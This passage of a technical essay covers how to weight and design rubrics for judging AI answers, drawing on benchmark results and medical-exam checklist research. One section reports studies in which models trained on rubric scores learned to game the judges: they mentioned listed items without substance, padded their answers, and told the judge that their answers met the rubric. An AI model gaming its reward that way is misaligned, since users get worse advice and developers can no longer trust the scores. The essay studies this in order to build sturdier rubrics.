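*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) goes further, arguing that weights are irrelevant when an organisation picks from the top of a list, because changing them leaves the order almost constant. But two normally distributed totals with a correlation of 0.98 still order 6% of pairs differently, and these tend to be the close pairs that a leaderboard is meant to settle.

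### Where the classical result fails

Wainer tried to prove that equal weights lose very little. He assumed uncorrelated variables whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and calculated the average loss from setting them all to 0.5. Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, shows that these assumptions can hold for three variables at most. An uncorrelated variable with a weight of about 0.5 explains about a quarter of the outcome's variance, so four or more of them would explain over 100%. (Wainer's loss of 1/96 of the variance per variable should also be 1/48.)

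Rozeboom then derives a more general approximation. Let *r* be the correlation between a weighted total and an equally weighted one, and let *c* be the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. For weights that have no special relation to the pattern of correlations,

$$r^2 \approx \frac{1}{1+c^2(1-R_k)}$$

where $R_k$ is the internal consistency of the *k* criteria. It comes from the Spearman–Brown formula, with the average correlation between criteria in place of the reliability of one item. So weights matter more if they are very uneven, if there are few criteria, or if the criteria hardly correlate. The formula is exact when all criteria have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, as in this table:

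| Weights | 4 criteria, correlation 0 | 4 criteria, correlation 0.2 | 20 criteria, correlation 0 | 20 criteria, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half carry 1 point, half carry 3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| One carries half of all the points | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

Moderate differences in weight have little effect on a long, correlated rubric, as the classical argument predicts. Rubric authors should worry about the case in the bottom row, where one of twenty criteria deserves half the points but equal weights give it a twentieth. Even with a correlation of 0.2 between criteria, the equally weighted and properly weighted totals would order about 22% of pairs differently. Verdicts on a single task may correlate less than that, since Yazdani and colleagues found only weak agreement between random halves of a rubric.

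The formula also assumes that the heavy weights are not concentrated in any one group of criteria, but rubric authors who weight by importance usually concentrate them in one group. For example, a rubric might have ten criteria on substance and ten on presentation, with correlations of 0.5 within each group and zero between the groups. If half the criteria in each group carry 3 points and the rest carry 1, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.99 with the equally weighted total. If all the substance criteria carry 3 points and all the presentation criteria carry 1, the correlation falls to 0.89.

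Dawes and Wainer put every variable on a common scale before adding, so that all have the same variance, but rubrics rarely do this with verdicts. A yes-or-no criterion that half the responses meet has about five times the variance of one that 95% meet, so giving them equal points doesn't weight them equally in Dawes's sense.

For any pair of responses, weights matter only if each response meets a criterion that the other doesn't. If one meets everything the other meets and more, it wins under any positive weights. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where weights do matter, using a question about the capital of France. One response answers Paris. The other gives a wrong answer but has a heading and a friendly closing, and it scores higher under equal weights. The first response meets the essential criterion but not the minor ones, and the second does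 the reverse, so the assumption of positive correlation fails in a case where a mistake matters most.

### Ways to choose the numbers

Equal weights need no data, nobody has to defend individual numbers, and they suit groups that can't agree. Dawes describes how Denver's policymakers disagreed about a new police bullet in the 1970s. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, suggested giving equal weight to its power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders, and the city council accepted the bullet that came out best. But ballistics experts' ratings for the two risks turned out to be almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights in effect gave one underlying property two-thirds of the total. Under equal weights, splitting a property into more criteria gives it a larger share of the total.

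Points set by an expert can reflect how serious a failure is, which equal weights and weights based on correlations cannot. A physician knows that leaving out an instruction to call an ambulance is worse than leaving out an explanation. But expert weights are expensive and subject to the splitting bias. Asking the expert for a few broad levels instead of exact numbers may help, since few people could defend the difference between 6 points and 7.

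A language model can assign points to thousands of rubrics cheaply, but Yang and colleagues cite research showing that models give inconsistent numerical ratings and that one rating influences the next when they rate several qualities together. To address this, developers commonly average several attempts or let the model choose only between levels of importance.

In pairwise comparison, people judge which of two criteria matters more, an easier task than assigning numerical weights directly. The number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the number of criteria, and the judgments can contradict one another.

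Weights learned from graded examples fit whatever the graders rewarded. This is an advantage if the aim is to reproduce their grades, but a risk if the graders were swayed by polish. In all the studies that Dawes summarises, weights inferred from people's overall predictions did worse than equal weights. Learning also needs a lot of data. By the ratio of 15 or 20 cases per variable, a rubric of twenty criteria would need 300 to 400 graded responses. RAND's criteria decomposition, which seems to have overfitted, had 85 synthetic samples, enough by this rule for four or five weights. (Whitened weights, which rely on correlations alone, need many responses too, but no grades.)

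### Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting

Yang and colleagues propose a version of pairwise comparison called *Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting* (ICW). It computes weights for one user request and its rubric, without looking at any responses:

1. A language model reads the request, the whole rubric and two of its criteria. It decides which criterion should cost more credit if a response fails it, or answers that neither should. It then judges the same pair again in the opposite order, because models often favour whichever option comes first. A rubric of *K* criteria needs *K*(*K* − 1) such requests.
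2. The method enters the results in a table **A** with a row and a column for each criterion. If the model preferred the row's criterion both times, the entry is a fixed number *a* greater than 1. If it preferred the column's criterion both times, the entry is 1/*a*. If the two answers conflict or the model had no preference, the entry is 1.
3. The weights are the *principal eigenvector* of the table, meaning the positive weights *w* that satisfy $\mathbf{A}w = \lambda w$ for the largest possible $\lambda$. Ideally every entry would equal the ratio of the two criteria's weights. If such weights exist, this equation finds them, and $\lambda$ equals *K*. Otherwise it finds a compromise in which beating an important criterion counts for more than beating a minor one.
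4. The method measures how badly the comparisons fit together by $(\lambda-K)/(K-1)$, divided by the average value for random tables of the same size. If this *consistency ratio* exceeds a threshold, the model compares every pair again, this time with its earlier answers and reasons in view. The new table replaces the old one only if its ratio is lower.

The mathematics comes from the decision analyst Thomas Saaty, who published it in 1977.

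The sales rubric shows what the method does. Suppose the model ranks naming the true cause above supporting it with figures, then considering other explanations, then clear presentation, and *a* is 2. The table is

$$\mathbf{A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2&2\\ 1/2&1&2&2\\ 1/2&1/2&1&2\\ 1/2&1/2&1/2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and the weights are about 0.39, 0.28, 0.20 and 0.14. Report A, which finds the true cause, now scores 0.80 instead of 0.75, and report B scores 0.33 instead of 0.50.

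The consistency ratio here is about 0.05, even though the model's comparisons don't contradict each other. If the cause counts twice as much as the figures, and the figures count twice as much as other explanations, the cause should count four times as much as other explanations, but the table allows only 2. A real contradiction gives a much higher ratio. If the model rated the first of three criteria above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first, the ratio would be about 0.43, and all three would get the same weight.

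The fixed number also limits how much the weights can differ, because the model only chooses the winner of each comparison, not the margin. Entries lie between 1/*a* and *a*, so no criterion can get more than $a^2$ times the weight of another. Suppose one essential criterion beats nineteen equally important minor ones. With *a* = 2 it gets 2/21 of the weight, less than 10%, and meeting three more minor criteria would more than make up for failing it. An author who finds that unacceptable needs a larger *a*, points set by hand, or a gate.

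### How ICW compares with other weights

The team tested ICW on six benchmarks in which a judge's scores have to pick out the better of two responses, with half credit for a tie. Every method used the same rubrics and the same verdicts from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so only the weights differed. GPT-4.1 compared the criteria, and it also supplied the numbers and importance levels for the other methods. The table gives the share of pairs that each method got right:

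| Benchmark | Equal | Numbers from a model | Importance levels from a model | Whitened | ICW | ICW's gain over equal, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 0.771 | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.795 | 2.4 | 3.1% |
| ResearchQA | 0.583 | 0.589 | 0.604 | 0.610 | 0.612 | 2.9 | 5.1% |
| JudgeBench | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.763 | 0.772 | 0.783 | 2.1 | 2.8% |
| RM-Chat | 0.740 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.769 | 2.9 | 3.8% |
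| Chat-Hard | 0.805 | 0.802 | 0.816 | 0.815 | 0.818 | 1.3 | 1.6% |
| Precise-IF | 0.720 | 0.723 | 0.744–0.746 | 0.744 | 0.762 | 4.2 | 5.8% |

The exact figure for importance levels on Precise-IF is 0.746. Yang and colleagues' headline improvement of up to 5.79% is the relative gain on that benchmark, where accuracy rose by 4.2 percentage points.

ICW did best on all six benchmarks. Its average gain over equal weights was 2.6 points, against 1.7 for whitening, 1.5 for importance levels and only 0.2 for numeric weights from a model. So having a model sort criteria into a few levels gets more than half of ICW's gain with much less computation. Pairwise comparison isn't enough by itself to match ICW, because MAPLE, which also compares criteria in pairs but doesn't check the answers for consistency, gained only 1.0 point on average.

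ICW beat the best other method on each benchmark by 0.2 to 1.3 points, and some of that lead may come from tuning. Yang and colleagues chose both *a* and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, and they don't describe a separate set of examples for making that choice. The choice of *a* probably doesn't decide whether ICW comes out ahead, because every value they tried from 2 upwards beat whitening, the strongest alternative, on average over four benchmarks.

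Two variations help show where the gain comes from. When the model compared all the pairs in one request, accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 0.783 to 0.758, slightly below equal weights. Without the revision step, accuracy fell from 0.818 to 0.804 on Chat-Hard but didn't change on JudgeBench. Across five judges on each benchmark, ICW beat equal weights in 29 of the 30 combinations, the exception being ResearchQA with GPT-4.1 mini, where it scored 0.3 points lower.

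None of this tests ICW against expert points, because the team removed any weights that came with the rubrics. They acknowledge that in fields such as healthcare a model may not know enough to judge which criteria matter. The method also takes a lot of computation. With GPT-4.1, the comparisons used about 40,000 to 186,000 input tokens (word fragments) per request, depending on the benchmark. The method can reuse the weights for every response to the same request, so this computation is easier to justify in training or a large comparison than for grading a few answers.

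### When the judge is surer about some criteria

Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, some systems use the judge's confidence, which is the logarithm of the probability it gives to "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, point out that equal weights then don't give criteria equal influence on the total score. They define a criterion's *reward gain*, $\Delta_k$, as the judge's average score for responses that truly meet the criterion minus its average score for those that don't. Meeting criterion *k* therefore raises the total by $w_k\Delta_k$ on average, rather than by $w_k$.

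For example, a judge's scores might average +10 when an answer uses a numbered list and −10 when it doesn't, but only +2 when it names the true cause and −2 when it doesn't. The gains are 20 and 4, so with equal weights the list counts five times as much as the cause. This effect is separate from the effect of pass rates on effective weight, and it tends to favour criteria that are easy to check.

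The obvious remedy is to rescale the scores so that every criterion has the same gain. Fan and colleagues did this using the correct labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. They measured the share of groups in which the scores ranked all the responses correctly, by the number of criteria each one truly meets. PointRubric is a public dataset with a label for every criterion. RubricHub-6 contains 565 groups of six responses, labeled by a model instead of people.

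| Judge and data | Confidence scores, before | After rescaling | Yes-or-no scores, before | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3% | 70.3% | 31.4% | 30.7% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9% | 12.4% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9% | 79.1% | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0% | 22.0% | 17.2% | 17.9% |

Equal influence made the ranking of confidence scores worse in every case but barely changed yes-or-no scores. The ranking got worse because rescaling also divides the judge's errors by the gain. If the typical error in the example is 4 on both criteria, it becomes 0.2 for the list and 1 for the cause. A small gain often means that the judge can't tell whether the response meets the criterion, and unequal influence had limited the effect of those doubtful verdicts.

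The imbalance can still do harm. Fan and colleagues divide the gap between two responses' total scores into three parts: the gap if every criterion had the average gain, the effect of unequal gains, and the judge's remaining errors. Unequal gains help the better response if it meets the high-gain criteria and hurt it if the other response does. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains helped the better response and 86.4% when they hurt it. Limiting extreme scores worked better than equalising the gains. The team's method clips every score to a range estimated from the group's own scores, which raised the share of correct rankings in all four cases, by 0.5 to 5.1 points.

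They also compared equal weights with PointRubric's official ones, which give 3 points to "hard" criteria and 1 to "soft" ones. Across two judges and five ways of transforming the scores, the official weights did worse than equal weights in four of the ten settings, the same in two and better in four. This is surprising because the official weights also define the correct ranking in this test, which should give them an advantage. If the judge is unreliable on the hard criteria, tripling their weight also triples the effect of its errors on the score.

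The differences are small, though. The percentages imply about 520 groups, so the official weights did worse than equal weights by two to five groups in the four worse settings and better by two to nine in the better ones. The result gives reason to doubt that importance weights always improve a ranking, but it doesn't show that equal weights are better. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings and worse by one group in the other. The largest gains came with yes-or-no scores, where unequal weights also break ties.

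### Which method to use

A few levels of points are probably enough for a rubric that an expert writes and many people will use. The author can start with equal points within each area, give more points to criteria whose failure would spoil the whole response, and check a few trade-offs by asking which of two imperfect responses should score higher. These comparisons are more informative than debating whether a criterion deserves 3 points or 4, since small changes rarely affect the ranking of responses when the rubric is long.

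If every request has its own automatically written rubric, no expert can review the points, and using importance levels from a model is a starting point that takes little compute. ICW is worth trying when the extra accuracy justifies thousands more tokens per rubric. Learned weights make sense when the same criteria apply to hundreds of graded responses, and the author should test them on responses not used to fit them.

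Whatever the method, the author can calculate effective weights on a sample of real responses. If a minor criterion produces a large share of the variance, it may be the only one on which the responses differ. Or the judge may be scoring it inconsistently, in which case rewriting the criterion is better than changing its points.

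## When a detailed rubric rewards covering the list over being right

Even carefully chosen weights give a misleading total if a response can earn most of the points without solving the task. *Checklist-filling* means earning points by mentioning the listed items while getting the answer wrong. A detailed rubric can also give a low score to a correct response that reaches the answer in a way the list doesn't cover.

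### Why easy items are the best value

Mentioning a listed item is usually easier than solving the task, and it earns points even if the answer is wrong. Anything that isn't on the list earns nothing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of models trained on rubric scores, describes the incentive in terms of the expected score. With positive weights, the expected score is the usual weighted average, with each verdict replaced by $p_k$, the probability that the response meets criterion *k*. Raising $p_k$ by 0.1 adds the same amount for every criterion of equal weight, however much skill it takes. The paper compares a correct triage decision (how urgently a patient needs care) with a reminder to stay hydrated. Suppose both are among ten equally weighted criteria. A writer who includes the reminder half the time can gain 0.05 by always including it, which takes one sentence. Raising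 the chance of a correct triage decision from 0.3 to 0.5 takes medical skill and adds only 0.02.

Splitting the other criteria without dividing their points makes the right answer count for less of the score. A response that fails only the criterion for the right answer scores 0.75 with four equal criteria and 0.95 with twenty. Dividing the points keeps that criterion's weight the same, but this helps only if the judge can tell a response that gives the answer from one that merely mentions it.

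### A wrong report with full marks and a right one with half

Suppose the true cause in the sales example is a fault in the firm's online checkout. Report C lists five possible causes, including the checkout fault, gives a few figures for each under tidy headings, and concludes that a new competitor is to blame. A judge who reads the criteria literally will give C 4/4, because it names the true cause, includes figures for it, considers other explanations and has a clear layout. A stricter judge will give C 2/4, failing it on the first two criteria because it doesn't name the fault *as* the cause.

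The analyst who wrote report D called customers who had stopped buying. They all described the same broken payment page, and the report explains this in one clear paragraph. It has no figures and discusses no rival explanations, so it also scores 2/4. D solves the firm's problem, but it can't score higher than C with either judge.

In the chemistry answers that Rao and Callison-Burch used, some correct work earned no itemised points. One question gave students a deliberately flawed answer about the bonds in the molecule methanimine and asked them to assess it. The rubric had seven criteria worth nine points. Human graders flagged 15 students' answers as correct overall, and 13 of these had full marks even though every criterion was marked false. Recalculating the scores from the criteria would give those 13 students zero.

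Rao and Callison-Burch explain that the graders had marked these answers holistically instead of going through the criteria. So the data don't show that the students took an unlisted route, since the graders may just have seen that an answer was right and left the boxes unticked. But the flag for a correct response is not one of the seven criteria, so it drops out of the converted rubric, and a judge that correctly credits one of these answers will still appear to be wrong. Partly for this reason, weighted criteria account for only 54% of the variation in the original scores on this question, compared with at least 98.5% on the other three. Graders had also adjusted 17% of the scores on this question by one or two points.

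Rubrics can also exclude valid approaches by design. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) considers it a flaw for a rubric to require a particular tool or method when the task allows several. Its example of a sound rubric, for a program that reads data files, gives points for reading them correctly and doesn't require a particular software library. The guide treats a missing criterion for an essential requirement as a separate flaw. This flaw helps wrong answers, because they lose no points for failing that requirement.

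Law examiners often face defensible answers that differ from the model solution. *SoK* (2026), on grading open-text legal answers, proposes separate scoring paths for alternative solutions. It also proposes judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, so that one mistake doesn't lose the candidate every later point.

### Checklists in medical examinations

Medical educators have argued for decades about exam candidates trying to cover everything on a checklist. In an *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE), candidates move between stations, performing tasks such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner scores them with a checklist of actions, overall rating scales, or both.

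The best-known criticism comes from Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*. The usual explanation is that experts recognise a problem early and skip questions that a beginner works through, losing a point for each one. Checklists can also give a beginner too much credit. *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* points out that they don't distinguish an expert from a novice who performs every step badly, so its test of doctors inserting breathing tubes also rated qualities such as coordination and timing.

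Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with overall ratings in a test of 53 surgery residents with one to six years of training. Each resident performed simulated operations at eight 15-minute stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave an overall rating, while another gave only an overall rating.

Consistency across stations was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.89 for overall ratings given after the checklist and 0.85 for overall ratings given without one. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeon's overall rating raised this to 71%. Filling in a checklist first didn't make a surgeon's overall rating more reliable or valid. These results favour overall ratings by experts, although level of training is only a rough guide to skill. Surgeons might also have rated residents higher when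 they recognised them as senior, and a checklist leaves less room for this bias.

Wood and Pugh (2019) questioned whether the claim about expertise holds generally, because it rests mainly on a study with only two psychiatry stations. They analysed results from 27 stations in tests of internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. At only one station did overall ratings rise with training while checklist scores didn't. At 13 stations, both rose equally. Checklists therefore seem to detect growing skill in most settings, though these residents were all less experienced than long-practising specialists, who might skip more steps.

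The wider evidence is similarly mixed. Across 45 studies of simulated clinical work, the pooled correlation between checklist scores and overall ratings was 0.76. Examiners agreed with each other about equally well using checklists (0.81) and overall ratings (0.78), but overall ratings were more consistent from station to station (0.80, against 0.69 for checklists).

Agreement between raters varies widely from study to study. In simulated pediatric emergencies, *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* found agreement above 0.9 for both the checklist and the global ratings. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* studied 144 residents, and eight raters rescored recordings of 22 of them. Agreement on the checklist was only 0.30 for whether actions were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely.

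What goes on the list may explain some of these differences. Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014), in *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, compared two versions of the same checklists. Medical teachers first wrote about 20 items for each of six cases. Four clinicians then picked out the items that help to distinguish between the competing diagnoses. The researchers calculated scores from both versions for 155 final-year students:

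| Measure | Full list | Diagnostic items only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the actors who filled in the checklist (kappa) | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| How well items separated strong students from weak ones | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Internal consistency | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Generalizability | 0.504 | 0.533 |

Consistency rose, even though shortening a list normally lowers it, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. That would happen if the items the clinicians left out were mostly noise. Yudkowsky and colleagues argue that students can perform such items without thinking, so the points for them don't reflect clinical reasoning. The estimate in the last row, of how well the scores would carry over to other conditions such as different cases, improved only slightly, so a short list still needs enough cases. But the study gives a good reason to choose items that depend on understanding the problem, even if the list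 is shorter.

### What happens when models train on the score

A model trained on rubric scores gets thousands of chances to find easy points, while a student sees a checklist's effects only a few times a year. In this training, called *reinforcement learning*, the model writes several answers to the same question, a judge scores them, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

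In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models not used in the training then checked the same answers against the same criteria.

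At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues measured what share of the criteria a model had just begun to earn credit for were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share of undeserved credit rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise.

They then classified 53,447 cases of undeserved credit. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response left unstated or unsupported. In the other 29%, the response mentioned a related idea or the general topic but not the specific point. Splitting criteria into atomic ones should prevent most errors of the first kind, so it can make a rubric harder to exploit. Splitting alone does not address the other two kinds, which make up almost two-thirds of the cases.

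Using a stronger judge didn't solve the problem. After the model's medical training with the strong judge, the panel preferred its answers on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales without the rubric, completeness improved by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

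Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the rubrics is partly responsible. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and the trained model met 42.5% of them, up from 27.6%. Criteria about avoiding faults or checking whether claims were true carried 8.6%, and the share it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. It is easier for a rubric's author to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could be false or misleading. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and "factual correctness" here was judged by models rather than checked against an answer key.

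*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes tests with answer keys. Its researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 on weighted sums of rubric verdicts, with a separate model for each subject. They measured the medical models in several ways. *Coverage* is the ordinary HealthBench score. *Appropriateness* uses another set of HealthBench criteria that physicians wrote, which played no part in the training. These ask whether the response gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating clearly that the person needs emergency care. MedQA consists of medical exam questions with known answers, and GPQA-Diamond does the same for graduate-level science. For the smaller model, the percentages were:

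| Measure | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 26.6 | 32.1 | +5.5 |
| Appropriateness | 54.1 | 26.0 | −28.1 |
| MedQA (medical model) | 65.2 | 62.6 | −2.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science model) | 41.1 | 44.7 | +3.6 |

Appropriateness fell sharply, but scores against the answer keys fell only slightly in medicine and rose in science. The larger model lost 0.2 points on MedQA and gained 6.9 on GPQA-Diamond. Even the 2.6-point loss may have little to do with adding up criteria. Training the smaller model to imitate sample answers, without any rubric score, lowered its MedQA score by 5.7 points but raised appropriateness to 66.3.

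The models seem to have kept most of their medical knowledge but become worse at giving people the advice they needed. Exam questions call for the decision directly, while a free answer requires choosing what to say first. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Length was only part of the problem, because a version trained to write answers 42% shorter still scored just 27.1 for appropriateness.

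Appropriateness is also a rubric score from a model judge, so it could be flawed. As a check, the researchers had two judges compare pairs of medical answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 94%.

The incentive to cover the list was visible before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the rubric score changed. Naming a concrete item without discussing it added 7.3 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test added 0.3. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, no more than the change of about one point from rewording an answer.

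Models can also learn to gain credit by telling the judge that their answers are correct or meet the rubric. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found responses that did this, and their scores fell when another judge regraded them with instructions to ignore such claims. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, one model's eight answers to the same prompt all received full marks in 41.2% of cases. In those cases, the rubric score could no longer separate better answers from worse ones, whether or not every answer deserved full marks.

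### Overall judgments and specific criteria under pressure

These results might suggest replacing the sum with one overall grade. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested something close to this by having the judge read the same criteria but return a single score for the whole list, then training new models on that score. In medicine, appropriateness ended at 36.7, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and coverage was also higher, at 34.9 against 32.1. The overall score was therefore harder to exploit, but it still left appropriateness far below the untrained model's 54.1.

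The advantage was much smaller in science, where the overall score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness. The science criteria were more demanding. For example, one required deriving a threshold energy from a particular physical law, which a response can't do by just mentioning the law. When the researchers added the name of a listed item to science answers, the score stayed the same in 195 of 300 cases. In medicine, naming an item earned about a third as much as adding real but unrequested content.

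Even with specific criteria, however, the science rubrics raised scores by 10.8 points on average for correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science, compared with 28.9 in medicine. Demanding criteria seem to force models to add real content instead of empty mentions, but they still reward adding too much.

Overall judgments made without a list also have weaknesses. A judge with no information about the right answer has to rely on what it knows and on how convincing the response looks, so a polished wrong answer can do well. Judges can also disagree. When the two judges compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90%. At least one of them must have judged quality poorly, and a model trained on one judge's verdicts would learn to write answers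 that the other dislikes. None of the training runs used an overall score without a list, so they don't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit one.

A criterion that states the correct answer leaves less room for this. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives the example "Identifies non-contrast helical CT scan as the most sensitive modality for ureteric stones". A response that recommends ultrasound as the most sensitive test fails this criterion, however confident or well written it is. If the criterion were "recommends suitable imaging", the judge would have to know which scan is best, and a confident tone might affect the verdict. For the sales rubric, "concludes that the checkout fault caused the fall" is also safer than "names the true cause", because report C can't meet it by including the fault in a list.

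When a task has no single right answer, the judge's instructions can at least separate mentioning a subject from dealing with it. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) has its judge use five levels, from a superficial mention to near-ideal treatment, and give no credit for length, headings or confident wording by themselves. Choosing a level requires some of the judgment that yes-or-no criteria avoid, so judges may disagree more often.

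A response that fails a criterion loses only the points attached to it, however precise the criterion is. *Rubrics as Rewards* describes an essential criterion as one without which "the response is invalid", but gives it a weight of 5. If a rubric has one essential criterion, naming the right scan, along with seven important criteria worth 3 points each and four optional ones worth 1 each, a response that names the wrong scan but meets every other criterion still scores 25/30, or 0.83.

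### Testing a rubric with a deliberately wrong answer

A rubric's author can check for checklist-filling in an afternoon, before anyone uses the scores:

1. Choose a task with a known answer and write a short, correct response.
2. Write a second response that mentions every item in the rubric, with plausible details, but reaches the wrong conclusion. If a criterion names the right answer, mention that answer and reject it.
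3. Write a third response that is correct but uses a method the rubric doesn't list.
4. Make two edited copies of the first response. Reword one without changing its meaning, and delete the conclusion or most important advice from the other.
5. Have the usual judge grade all five with the rubric, and then give each an overall grade without it.

Both correct responses should score clearly higher than the wrong one, and deleting the key advice should lower the score far more than rewording does. If the overall grades put the responses in the right order but the rubric scores don't, the problem is in the criteria, their points or the verdicts on them. If the overall grades and the rubric scores both rank the wrong response higher, the judge may be unable to identify the correct answer, and more specific criteria may help.

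The separate verdicts show what to change. If the judge credits items that the wrong response only mentions, the rubric's author can reword those criteria or try a better judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family and measures the share of criteria that the ordinary judge accepts but the stronger one rejects. If every verdict is right and the wrong response still scores too high, the problem is the points or how they are combined. If the third response scores badly, the rubric probably requires a particular method.

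One task isn't enough, because an unusually easy or hard criterion could decide the result. Ten or twenty give a better idea of how often the wrong response wins. Some can be impossible, such as explaining a fall in sales from records that don't contain the cause. *RubricArmor* (2026) mentions recent benchmarks that test rubrics with deliberately misleading answers to such tasks, where a response that claims to have succeeded shouldn't score well.

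The sales rubric fails this test because the correct report D never scores higher than the wrong report C. Criterion 1 could instead be "concludes that the checkout fault caused the fall", and criterion 2 could be "gives evidence for that conclusion". Even with the literal judge, D would then rise to 0.75 and C would stay at 0.50, as long as criterion 2 counts only evidence for the checkout fault.

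## Keeping an essential failure from being offset by small points

Rewording a criterion can stop a judge from marking a wrong answer as correct, but the response still keeps the points it earns on other criteria. If a rubric has *n* equally weighted criteria, a response that fails only the essential one scores 1 − 1/*n*, or 0.95 with twenty criteria. A rubric's author can prevent this by changing the weights or the scoring formula, but every remedy has a drawback.

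### How much of the score survives

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* defines *failure score retention* (FSR) as the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing exactly one *core* criterion and meeting all the others. If *C* is the set of core criteria,

$$\mathrm{FSR}=1-\frac{\min_{i\in C}|w_i|}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

The denominator is the sum of the absolute values of all weights, including penalties. If all weights are positive, FSR is 1 minus the lowest-weighted core criterion's share of the total points.

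One of the guide's examples is a memo recommending whether to freeze a project for external review. A badly weighted rubric gives 5 points each for the right filename, a particular error figure and clear headings, but only 1 for the right recommendation. If the recommendation is the only core criterion, FSR is 1 − 1/16, or 0.94. A better rubric gives 5 points for the recommendation and its reason, 3 for the figure and 1 for the filename, which lowers FSR to 1 − 5/9, or 0.44. But if the figure is also core, FSR is 1 − 3/9, or 0.67, because it depends on the core criterion with the fewest points.

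Across 60 expert-written rubrics, FSR averaged 0.950. A high FSR is less alarming when a rubric has many core criteria. With ten, at least one must carry a tenth of the points or less, so FSR can't be below 0.9. Core criteria carried about 84% of the weight on average, so many of these rubrics probably had several. More worryingly, in 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed the comparison, less essential criteria tended to carry more points. However, a panel of five expert roles played by GPT-5.5 decided what was essential, and real specialists might disagree with it.

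### Six remedies on the sales reports

In the split version of the sales rubric, which has seven one-point criteria, report B blames the wrong cause but beats report A by 5/7 to 3/7. A *gate* is a criterion whose failure cancels or caps the score, whatever else the response meets. If criterion 1, "names the true cause", becomes a gate that cancels the score, A stays at 3/7 and B falls to 0, which restores the right order. Other remedies can restore it too:

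| Rule | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Criterion 1 worth 4 points | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Failing criterion 1 cancels the score | 0.43 | 0 |
| Failing criterion 1 caps the score at 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Blaming a wrong cause costs 3 points | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Score on criteria 1 and 2 × score on the rest | 0.20 | 0 |
| Plain sum with a separate verdict on criterion 1 | 0.43, pass | 0.71, fail |

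The simplest remedy is to give the essential criterion more weight, but in a long rubric it needs a lot more. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion and nineteen one-point criteria, and a response that fails only the essential one should score no more than 0.5. The essential criterion then needs 19 points, and a response that meets only that criterion gets the same score of 0.5. This method also doesn't work for several essential criteria, because they can't each carry half the points.

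A gate that cancels the score works at any length, but it helps only when one of the responses fails it. Among reports that name the true cause, the four items about other explanations still carry 57% of the points, so the author has to fix the weights as well. The gate's wording matters even more than usual, because a judge who read it literally would pass Report C, which lists the true cause but blames a different one.

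A cap is milder, but it has to be below the score of the lowest-scoring response that should rank above the capped one. A cap of 0.60 would still leave B above A.

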